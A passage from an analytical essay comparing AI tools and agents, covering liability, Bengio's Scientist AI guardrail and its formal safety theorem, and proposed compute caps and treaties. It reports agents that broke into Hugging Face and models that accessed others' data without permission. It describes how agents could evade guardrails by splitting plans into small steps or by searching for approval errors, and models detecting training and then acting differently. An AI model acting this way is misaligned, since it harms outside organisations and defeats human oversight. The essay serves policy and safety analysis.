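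Court rulings create a similar but more mixed incentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the driver was using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Most of the award was punitive damages, and a penalty that large gives carmakers a strong reason to control what they sell. But the jury also put two thirds of the blame on the driver. A company can therefore shift part of the blame onto a person by keeping them nominally in charge, whether or not they can supervise the machine.

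Insurers have so far treated AI tools and agents alike. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can refuse to pay when generative AI causes harm that a business liability policy would normally cover. The exclusions apply to both a chatbot that defames a customer and an agent that floods a warehouse, so they make both riskier to use and give a business no particular reason to choose the chatbot. Insurance would favour tools only if premiums rose with how much freedom the customer gave the system, as car premiums rise with engine power.

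### Harm to outsiders

The business case for keeping AI under control works when whoever loses control pays for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which that didn't happen, including American steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Companies there competed by cutting safety, because passengers and workers were the ones harmed and couldn't easily judge the danger beforehand. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay for the harm. The business case for control therefore doesn't require a ban on agents, but it does require government regulation.

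The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers are currently under pressure to outpace their rivals whatever the consequences, and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems do. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example of this market failure. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, whereas investigators of a plane crash can usually identify the faulty part and its maker. As a result, no social media company has had to pay much for the harm, and competition from TikTok pushed the others to rely on such algorithms more heavily.

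In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' data without permission, as the software engineer Martin Fowler recounts in *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026). Fowler compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The affected organisations hadn't chosen to use these agents and had no say in how they were controlled.

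These incidents also pose a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, so licences, customers and insurers can help limit them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and nobody had bought them or asked a regulator to approve them for sale.

The attack did give customers a warning. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many security experts now tell companies to treat AI agents much like employees who might go rogue. A company following this advice will pay more for an agent with narrow permissions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

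But Fortune also reports doubts about having software read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which is one of the main ways to monitor it. The attack suggested that this may not work very well, and it would work much worse if future agents stopped reasoning in ordinary language. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right values didn't seem "particularly hard". It is harder than that if two of the leading developers couldn't keep their own agents inside a test.

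### Armies and criminals

Customers and courts have little influence over criminals and not much more over armies at war. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves military AI out of its analysis, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. For civilian AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect countries to behave as they did with nuclear power. Accidents at a power station mostly harm the country that built it, so countries never raced to build unsafe reactors, and public fear held the industry back. But countries did race to build nuclear weapons. If military agents give a similar advantage, the civilian market's preference for controllable products won't stop governments from building them.

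In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that criminals also avoid the delays that slow everyone else down, because they don't have to retrain staff, redesign a workflow or satisfy a regulator before using a new system. They propose making targets harder to damage. Schools, hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, and firms that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and have been free to download, and that defenders have found them very useful.

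This may well be good policy, but while it protects people from other people's agents, it does nothing to make criminals prefer tools. It also relies on governments to spend money before a disaster, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the United States has done badly.

### Evidence that would count against this view

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep growing quickly, so they test their view by the speed of adoption, not by whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough. In 2025 they knew of no case in which people had rapidly adopted AI for tasks with serious consequences, even where no regulation prevented it. It would be strong evidence against their view if banks and hospitals gave new agents wide authority within months of release and took customers from more careful rivals, especially if they kept those customers after an accident.

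Drexler's version needs a different test, which could compare two companies doing the same kind of project. One would use separate services, with staff making the decisions between one service and the next, while the other would put a single agent in charge throughout. If the agent regularly produced better results for less money, even in slow fields such as drug development, that would undermine Drexler's claim that bounded services are the natural form of advanced AI.

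In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk given in July, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The 2025 guide was more dismissive, saying that the field was nowhere near self-improving AI, but it conceded that if he and Kapoor were mistaken, they would probably be "wrong wholesale".

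By October 2026, Narayanan saw the market leaning the opposite way from Karnofsky's forecast. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) says that the dominant programme in Silicon Valley aims almost entirely at automating human work, partly because of economic incentives. Unger and Narayanan see a small but growing number of businesses turning to AI that works alongside people after disappointing attempts at full automation, and they call their own position a minority one.

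## The view that non-agentic AI can guard against agents

Yoshua Bengio doesn't expect companies to give up agents voluntarily. At Davos in 2025, he called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" (Fortune, 2026). He wants to build a highly capable AI with no goals of its own and have it check what other people's agents propose to do. He calls this system Scientist AI, and he launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

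*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists with their research, acting as a guardrail on agents, and helping researchers design smarter AI without relying on agents. The guardrail matters most for competition, because a company could keep its agent and add a check. Software can also review an action much faster than a person, which would weaken Branwen's argument that human approval causes delays.

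That 2025 paper used no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned its idea into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace the danger to two standard steps in training language models. Learning to imitate human text may teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding answers that people approve of teaches it to influence those people. Their design changes both the training data and what the training rewards.

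### Recording who said what

A language model trained on thousands of company statements that products are safe learns to write similar statements. Scientist AI would first rewrite each statement as a record of who said it. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats Scientist AI as one of a larger set of safety controls, gives the example of a company that declared its product safe on a particular date. The record would be evidence that the company said so, but would not establish that the product is safe. The system would accept as fact only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements.

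The Predictor, a neural network, then learns to explain these records. A companion model, the Explainer, suggests reasons why the company might have made its statement, such as a wish to sell the product, and must always include the possibility that the statement is true. The Predictor assigns each possibility a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability obtained by updating a starting probability (the prior) on all the evidence in the dataset.

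Suppose the product has a 50% chance of being safe before any evidence. Companies call 95% of safe products safe, but also 80% of unsafe ones. The company's statement raises the probability only to 54%, because the company would probably have said the same about an unsafe product. If a laboratory test passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass then raises the probability from 54% to 92%. A model that imitated company statements would have called the product safe from the start.

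Bengio and colleagues expect facts to provide the best explanations in most subjects, because one fact can account for many statements. A drug's side effect, for example, could explain patients' complaints in several countries, articles in several languages and a new warning on the packet. They suggest testing this assumption by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and checking that the answers are consistent.

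The Scientist AI proposal gives requirements for the rewriting step but no finished algorithm, and one could be hard to build. Even a published table of measurements is a claim that someone took those measurements, and some authors make up their data. Recording nearly everything as a claim is safer, but it leaves the Predictor with few facts to rely on outside science and mathematics. The rewriting would also have to be automatic, since nobody could rewrite billions of documents by hand. If an ordinary language model did it, the model's mistakes and biases could enter the data that Scientist AI treats as fact.

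### Training with no stake in the outcome

The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset and gets a perfect score only if it outputs the posterior. Training must never reward or penalise it for what happens after people use its answers, a property called consequence invariance. The Predictor can still forecast consequences, which a guardrail needs to do to estimate whether an action will do harm. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as separating understanding from any preference about how the world unfolds.

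The rule also restricts how developers choose between versions of the Predictor. LawZero could not give two versions to different customers and keep the one they use more, as software companies often do, because it would be selecting a Predictor for its effects on people. If later events prove the Predictor wrong, developers may add those events to the data for a new Predictor, but may not use them to correct the current one. Other parts of the system, such as a program that picks which database to search, may still learn by trial and error, as long as success means a better fit to the fixed data.

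The formal definition relies on symmetry. If two futures were equally likely before the system went into use, swapping them should swap the system's answers and change nothing else. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Published forecasts influence the direction, so a predictor could steer the number by forecasting the moves it needed. To steer the number to 10, it would have to push upwards at both 5 and −5. This would break the symmetry, which requires an upward push at 5 to be matched by an equal downward push at −5.

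But a predictor that always pushed the number towards 0 would satisfy the definition, since its pushes on either side of 0 mirror each other. The definition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that it's difficult to test whether a system meets the definition by watching what it does, so people would have to check how developers built the training process.

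### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can help cause the event it describes. Suppose a widely trusted AI predicts whether a bank will fail this month. If the published risk is low, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If it is high, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. A published forecast of either 20% or 99% would therefore be accurate.

A reward for accuracy would therefore be enough to give the AI a reason to ruin the bank, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict. A common measure of accuracy is expected squared error, where lower is better. If the bank has a 20% chance of failing, a forecast of 20% has an expected error of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). If the AI raises that chance to 99% and forecasts 99%, the expected error falls to 0.0099 (0.99 × 0.01).

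*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes avoiding this with counterfactual questions. The AI would predict what happens in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. In the bank example, it would estimate the chance of failure if nobody saw the forecast, so announcing the forecast couldn't change the right answer. Researchers call an AI that answers only such questions a counterfactual oracle. Bengio and colleagues say their design takes inspiration from a similar idea in a 2017 proposal by James Babcock, Janos Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy for containing AI.

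Counterfactual answers remove the incentive to manipulate, but they can be less useful. Suppose a bank would have a 25% chance of failing if no forecast were published, but publishing that figure starts a run on the bank. The figure is then far too low for the real world, even though it is correct for the imagined one. This problem gets worse as more people rely on the AI, because a world without it becomes less like the one they live in. A guardrail can't rely on counterfactual questions of this kind, because it has to predict what would happen if the system released an answer.

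The 2026 design therefore has the Predictor estimate the consequences of publishing each possible forecast, without rewarding it for the actual consequences. A scaffold then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. In the bank example, it would find both 20% and 99%, and could choose 20% because that forecast does less harm. The system's choice still affects the outcome, but it follows a written rule that people can inspect.

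### The guardrail rule

The guardrail compares the chance of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer. It does this in log-odds. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. The guardrail withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that people set in advance.

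Suppose the predicted chance of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds an answer and 1% if it releases the answer. The log-odds of harm are about −6.9 and −4.6, so releasing the answer raises them by about 2.3. The guardrail withholds the answer if the threshold is 2 and releases it if the threshold is 3. It could check an agent's actions in the same way, as long as the agent has a safe alternative when the guardrail blocks an action.

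With a threshold of 2, an answer may multiply the odds of harm by up to 7.4, and with a threshold of 3 by up to 20. How much danger that adds depends on how likely the harm already was:

| Chance of harm if withheld | Limit on the chance of harm at threshold 2 | Limit at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 1% | 7% | 17% |
| 10% | 45% | 69% |

The rule is strict about disasters that would otherwise be very unlikely and lenient about those that are already fairly likely. If other people's agents had raised the chance of a disaster to 10%, a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would allow an action that raised it to 44%.

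An agent could also split a dangerous plan into steps that each pass. Ten steps that each add 0.5 to the log-odds would all pass at a threshold of 2, but together they would add 5 and raise a risk of 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a limit on the total risk as well as on each step, but they leave the details to future work.

People must also define the harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that holds up against a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human goals. They think an imperfect definition is enough for a guardrail, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. But the agent that the guardrail is meant to restrain may have good reason to look for loopholes.

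### What the 2026 theorem bounds

Even honest training might, by bad luck, produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in the cases that matter. The 2026 theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this at every point in training.

The proof groups all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior. Some fraction of each group is dangerous, meaning that even with the guardrail in place, using one of these Predictors would raise the risk of harm above a total limit that people have set. The theorem then states that

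probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of any group that is dangerous before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, and for the chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, the Predictor must err at 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If 1% of Predictors make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because nothing in the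 training selects for dangerous Predictors.

Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors would be far from independent, since one network makes all 10,000 estimates. If the network wrongly believed that flattery never harms anyone, for example, that one belief could cause thousands of errors. R would then be vastly larger than in the illustration, though it might still be small. Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but finding none wouldn't show that it's small.

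The theorem also covers only the risk that a Predictor behaves as if it had a hidden harmful goal. It does not cover people who misuse honest answers, mistakes caused by too little data or computing, or agents that developers build around the Predictor. Its standard for safety is what the dataset implies, so even a perfect Predictor could miss a danger that has left no trace in the data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges these limits and says the argument is not an absolute guarantee.

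The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, which is a serious omission for a guardrail because an agent can search for them. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that proposes a single harmful action will almost certainly fail, but one that proposes 10,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The theorem relies on Predictors whose errors fit together being rare, but here the agent finds the errors and combines them. The agent's operator could sensibly shut it down after a few refusals, but the theorem doesn't include that precaution.

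Scientist AI may be harder to manipulate with text. If an agent writes "ignore previous instructions" in a message, the Predictor should receive this only as a record of what the agent wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but it would not stop an attacker who corrupted the training data or the step that rewrites text into such records.

### A small organisation without a public prototype

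As of late November 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published a working Predictor or tests of one. Earlier that month, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it as a system researchers were still building.

In an experiment published by LawZero, existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect that researchers had disturbed their internal activity and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods disturb a network in a similar way, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and might then behave differently once in use. This gives developers another reason to doubt tests of ordinary models, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work.

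LawZero now has much more money to test this view. It had raised over US$35 million by August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which LawZero plans to spend on researchers, computing in Canada and an office in Berlin (LawZero, 2026). LawZero also reported a donation of computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA but didn't give the amount (LawZero, 2026).

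LawZero remains tiny beside the companies whose agents it hopes to check. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July and hoped to have 100 within a year. He put OpenAI's valuation that March at US$852 billion. The Canadian and German money is less than a thousandth of that valuation, though a valuation isn't the same as a budget.

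The gap matters because a guardrail works only if it can identify what an agent is doing. If an agent finds a flaw in a power station's software that the Predictor can't recognise, the Predictor's estimate of the risk will be honest but too low. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that Scientist AI gets safer with more computing power, because it comes closer to the one correct set of probabilities. If so, an organisation with little computing power would have a less safe version.

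Bengio and colleagues think a Predictor could in principle match a language model's predictive power with the same data and computing. However, they rule out starting from a trained language model except as an experiment, even though doing so would save much of the cost. LawZero may still end up building on existing language models. Patriquin reports that its immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models, and that it hasn't settled on a final product. Catherine Saine, a LawZero executive, imagines building its methods into models from firms such as the Canadian AI company Cohere. A guardrail based on an ordinary language model might be useful, but the theorem would not cover it.

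### The price of checking every step

A guardrail takes time even if no person is involved. Suppose an agent does a job in 1,000 steps of two seconds each, or 33 minutes. A one-second check on each step makes the job take 50 minutes. The Predictor can also reason more slowly, by having the Explainer suggest several sets of considerations and averaging over them. If this slower check takes 20 seconds a step, the job takes about six hours. If the company uses the quick check on every step and the slow one only on the riskiest 2%, the job takes about 57 minutes.

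The faster arrangement relies on the quick check to flag risky steps. Bengio and colleagues say quick predictions may be incoherent and unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where an agent is perhaps most likely to do something dangerous. A company would therefore save time by relying on the less reliable form of prediction.

False alarms could delay the job more than the checks do. If the guardrail blocks 1% of harmless steps, it interrupts the job ten times, and if a person needs five minutes to resolve each interruption, that adds 50 minutes. A guardrail should refuse when it's unsure, so a weaker Predictor would cause more interruptions. An operator with impatient customers could avoid many of them by raising the threshold from 2 to 5, and outsiders might never know. The company could still advertise its guardrail, even though it would now block very little.

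Bengio and colleagues address the worry that rivals would outcompete a non-agentic system. They point out that a scaffold could search databases and run programs for the Predictor, which would then use the results in its answer. This answers part of Branwen's argument that acting improves thinking, because the system can get information it lacks. But the design rules out training the Predictor on the results of its own actions. If such training produces the best agents, the Predictor may fall behind the agents it checks.

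A guardrail could also help a company win business. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that people use AI without trusting it, and that the gap between use and trust is growing. A hospital that would never let an unguarded agent schedule operations might let a guarded one do it. Companies would have this incentive to install guardrails only if customers could tell a strict one from a weak one.

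### Agents without guardrails

A guardrail restrains only agents whose operators install it. A cautious bank may well install one, but a ransomware gang won't, and an army may refuse if it thinks hesitation will lose a battle. Developers would also need to use guardrails during testing, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had not yet been released to customers. A law could require careless companies to install guardrails, but it would do little to stop criminals from leaving them out.

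Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough. He told Fortune that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has appointed a prominent board partly to guard against this. *AI Safety* also calls for independent verification and operational controls alongside Scientist AI. These measures could make a guarded system more trustworthy, but people would still need a defence against agents they don't control.

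Predictors could provide part of that defence in computer security, where much of the work is prediction. Defenders want to know whether a program has a flaw, whether a login belongs to an intruder and which of a hundred repairs is most urgent. Accurate probabilities would be especially useful. If disconnecting a server costs a company $10,000 and leaving an intruder in it costs $2 million, the company should disconnect the server when the chance of an intruder is above 0.5%. It therefore needs an AI that can tell a risk of 0.2% from one of 2%.

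A tool is well suited to finding flaws before an attack, when engineers have time to review its warnings and make repairs. But attackers can also use predictions, and they may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender finds and repairs 95. An attacker with much weaker software finds 20 of the original 100 at random. The attacker has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five that remain. The defender does better if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both sides will then tend to find the same ones.

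Waiting for human approval becomes a bigger problem once an attack has started. An agent that breaks into a new machine every two minutes will reach 30 machines while a person spends an hour considering the Predictor's warning. The company will want software that disconnects machines by itself. The company could limit the damage from a mistake by giving that software no other powers, but the software and the Predictor would together be a narrow agent.

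The guardrail rule would also need to change, because it is based on the assumption that withholding an answer or action is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis. During an attack, a guardrail that blocks the defender's actions whenever it's unsure would help the attacker.

Before an engineered virus is released, predictors could help by improving the screening of DNA orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. They would help less after a release, because the slow steps in making a vaccine are not computational.

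LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues want to develop safety cases for agents built around a trusted Predictor. In such an agent, a scaffold would hold the goal and propose actions, and the Predictor would check them. This agent might be much safer than one trained to pursue rewards, because people could read its goal in the code. But its safety would need an argument separate from the one for non-agentic tools. LawZero's interest in building such agents suggests that even a leading supporter of non-agentic AI expects people to want systems that act.

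## The view that tools are safe only if agents are prohibited

Guardrails work only on agents whose operators install them. Some researchers conclude that tools can last only under a rule that stops everyone, including governments, from building the most dangerous kinds of agent. They expect little from one country acting alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

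Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has a detailed plan for a rule that would leave tools legal.

### Three properties, at most two at once

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing those tasks as well as a human expert). He would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, though systems with two would need careful management. A driverless car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant could be general and autonomous but not very intelligent, and an oracle could be general and highly intelligent but passive.

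Aguirre calls all of these "Tool AI", so his use of the term covers some agents, such as the driverless car. He wants to stop agents that are also general and highly capable. Bengio would keep the intelligence and remove the goals and the power to act, whereas Aguirre would let each developer choose which property to give up.

Aguirre thinks the world would lose surprisingly little. AlphaFold, for example, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, but says people could still build the riskier systems later, once they knew how to do it safely. Sytsma's simulations suggested a much larger economic loss, but they compared tools with agents that can replace people throughout the economy, whereas Aguirre would allow some agents.

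A harder problem for Aguirre is that, as he admits, pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others. He also admits that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that are bad at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would be less useful to a customer who wants a plan.

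### Aguirre's four measures

The first measure is to count computing power in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers would report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. About 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips can reach that speed, and they would need nearly four months to do 10^25 operations. The count for a small model trained on a large model's outputs would include the large model's total, so developers couldn't use this kind of copying to avoid the count.

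The second measure is a pair of hard caps set 100 times higher, at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running. No model had reached the training cap when Aguirre wrote in March 2025.

Third, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm without anyone having to prove they were careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim full damages from any company involved, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was small, weak, narrow, passive or provably safe.

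In the earlier example, a firm chooses between a tool and a more profitable agent that might cause an accident. If the firm had to pay for all the damage instead of a tenth, the highest yearly risk worth taking would fall from 5% to 0.5%. But if it would go bankrupt after paying a fifth of the damage, the limit would be 2.5%. A catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns, and Aguirre agrees that liability can't prevent disasters on that scale. He proposes it mainly because legislators could introduce it faster than full regulation.

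The fourth measure is licensing. Developers would have to present a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough, and the requirements would rise with the system's properties:

| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk; possibly an approved safety case |
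| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on major harm, and a permanent off switch |
| Above either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

Only the last row is an outright ban, and it depends on computing power alone. It would prohibit even an oracle with no goals if training it took more than 10^27 FLOP. A general, capable agent below that cap could in principle get a licence, though Aguirre expects most companies wouldn't try because they couldn't give the guarantee and their executives wouldn't accept the liability.

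Agency matters more for the exemptions. To count as passive, a system must be very limited in its ability to act or do complex tasks by itself, "even under modest modification". A programmer can turn a capable chatbot into an agent by adding a scaffold, so many of today's general models would probably fail the test, even if their makers sold them only as chatbots. Aguirre's rules would therefore put pressure on developers to build oracles that resist being turned into agents, which nobody has yet shown how to do for highly capable systems.

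### A prize that nobody could keep

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre tries to remove the reason for racing. He argues that superintelligent agents would absorb their builders' power. Controlling such a system would mean being able to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He gives three reasons why people would lose these abilities:

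- Control sets people against a system that is faster and better at strategy than they are.
- Even a system that shared their aims would think too quickly, and in too much depth, for their control to mean anything.
- Competition pushes developers to hand over decisions before they have built proper controls.

Aguirre compares the builders to a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the speed of their company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. Even loyal staff could start working around them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive" (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*). It extends Branwen's argument that waiting for human approval costs the firm money, adding that the slow human also ends up with no real authority.

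If governments believed this, they would see no value in winning the race. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his earlier essay, Aguirre describes an American race with China as "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first".

However, they would have to believe it almost completely. Suppose a government thinks it would have a 10% chance of keeping control of a superintelligence, and that losing control would ruin every country, whoever built it. If its rival is holding back, the government should too, since building one would mean a 90% chance of ruin for a 10% chance of dominance. But if it expects the rival to go ahead, it faces the 90% risk anyway, and building first would at least give it the 10% chance of dominance. So Aguirre's argument removes the motive to race only if each side also trusts the other to stop, and they would still need some way to check.

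The argument also applies only to superintelligence. A company can make a lot of money from an agent that is no better than a human accountant, and each small improvement brings in more customers. Nobody knows exactly at what point agents start taking power from their developers instead of giving them more, so every developer can hope to stop just before that point.

### The statement and the draft treaty

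In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Early supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The organisers' own polling found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and only 5% supported the status quo, writes Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

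The statement's preamble praises "innovative AI tools", but its ban depends on a system's level of ability rather than on whether it is a tool or an agent. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would therefore cover an oracle that capable even if it had no goals, but not an agent that could replace most office workers, as long as some people could still outperform it on enough cognitive tasks.

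Campaigners had already drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Abecassis work, published a far more detailed draft in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would inspect data centres and approve training.

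MIRI would limit training to 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require developers to get approval for anything above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the limit. Nobody could train another model with that much computing, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same computing.

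Here is how the proposals treat tools and agents.

| Proposal | What it bans | Tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Legal below superintelligence | Legal below superintelligence |
| Aguirre's plan | Training or running a model above the caps | Legal below the caps | Legal below the caps; general, capable ones need special approval |
| MIRI's draft | Superintelligence, training above 10^24 FLOP and some research | Existing models and approved new ones stay legal | Same as for tools |

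MIRI has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions and pursues tasks. This limit comes closer than the others to restricting agency, but it restricts only the amount of post-training, and developers could use the permitted amount to make a model more agentic.

Much of the gap between Aguirre's and MIRI's numbers comes from their different aims. Aguirre wants a large industry of powerful tools, while MIRI wants to stop general AI from advancing, possibly for decades, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. A company could build a much better general-purpose oracle under Aguirre's plan but probably not under MIRI's. The AI Futures Project, another nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

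### Counting chips

Both plans regulate computing power because inspectors can count it. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Big data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The 100,000 H100s needed to reach Aguirre's speed cap use about 70 megawatts at full load, before cooling, enough for more than 50,000 American homes.

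Aguirre would also build checks into the chips. A chip might need regular permission to keep working, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if an inspector's computer gets a signed reply within a millisecond of a request, the chip must be within 150 kilometres. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks are ready, because the methods are at an early stage and an owner could decline to install the software. They want inspectors to have physical access at first.

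Small clusters are a bigger problem. MIRI would move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric ovens, and cost around $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they could pass the 10^22 approval limit in about a week, but would take two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. After two more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10^24 model in under three months.

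Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They acknowledge that this is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a new training method can fit in a few pages of mathematics, which are much harder to find than a warehouse full of chips. The ban could also affect more science than intended if officials can't tell in advance which ideas will make AI more powerful.

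### Permitted models in use

Seeing what people do with a permitted model is harder still. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 100 tokens a second therefore uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, which is a five-millionth of Aguirre's speed cap and about a fiftieth of what one H100 can do. The amount is the same whether the text is advice to a doctor or a series of commands to a computer, so an inspector who measures only computing can't tell a tool from an agent.

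Inspectors could read the text instead, but that would mean surveillance of ordinary users. A data centre's owner could keep records of which programs a model is connected to, and officials could check those records after an accident. Neither method would work for a model that people can download and run at home. Aguirre recognises this problem and would tightly restrict which powerful models companies can release to the public, because users can usually remove the safeguards.

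MIRI's plan largely avoids the issue by stopping training before anyone has a model that would be catastrophic to use. Scher and colleagues say that if such a model already existed, governments would also have to control its use, which would take "more invasive measures". This part of the plan has become less convincing since OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The break-in didn't cause a catastrophe, but it showed that people already have agents capable of serious harm, and a limit on new training wouldn't stop those agents from running.

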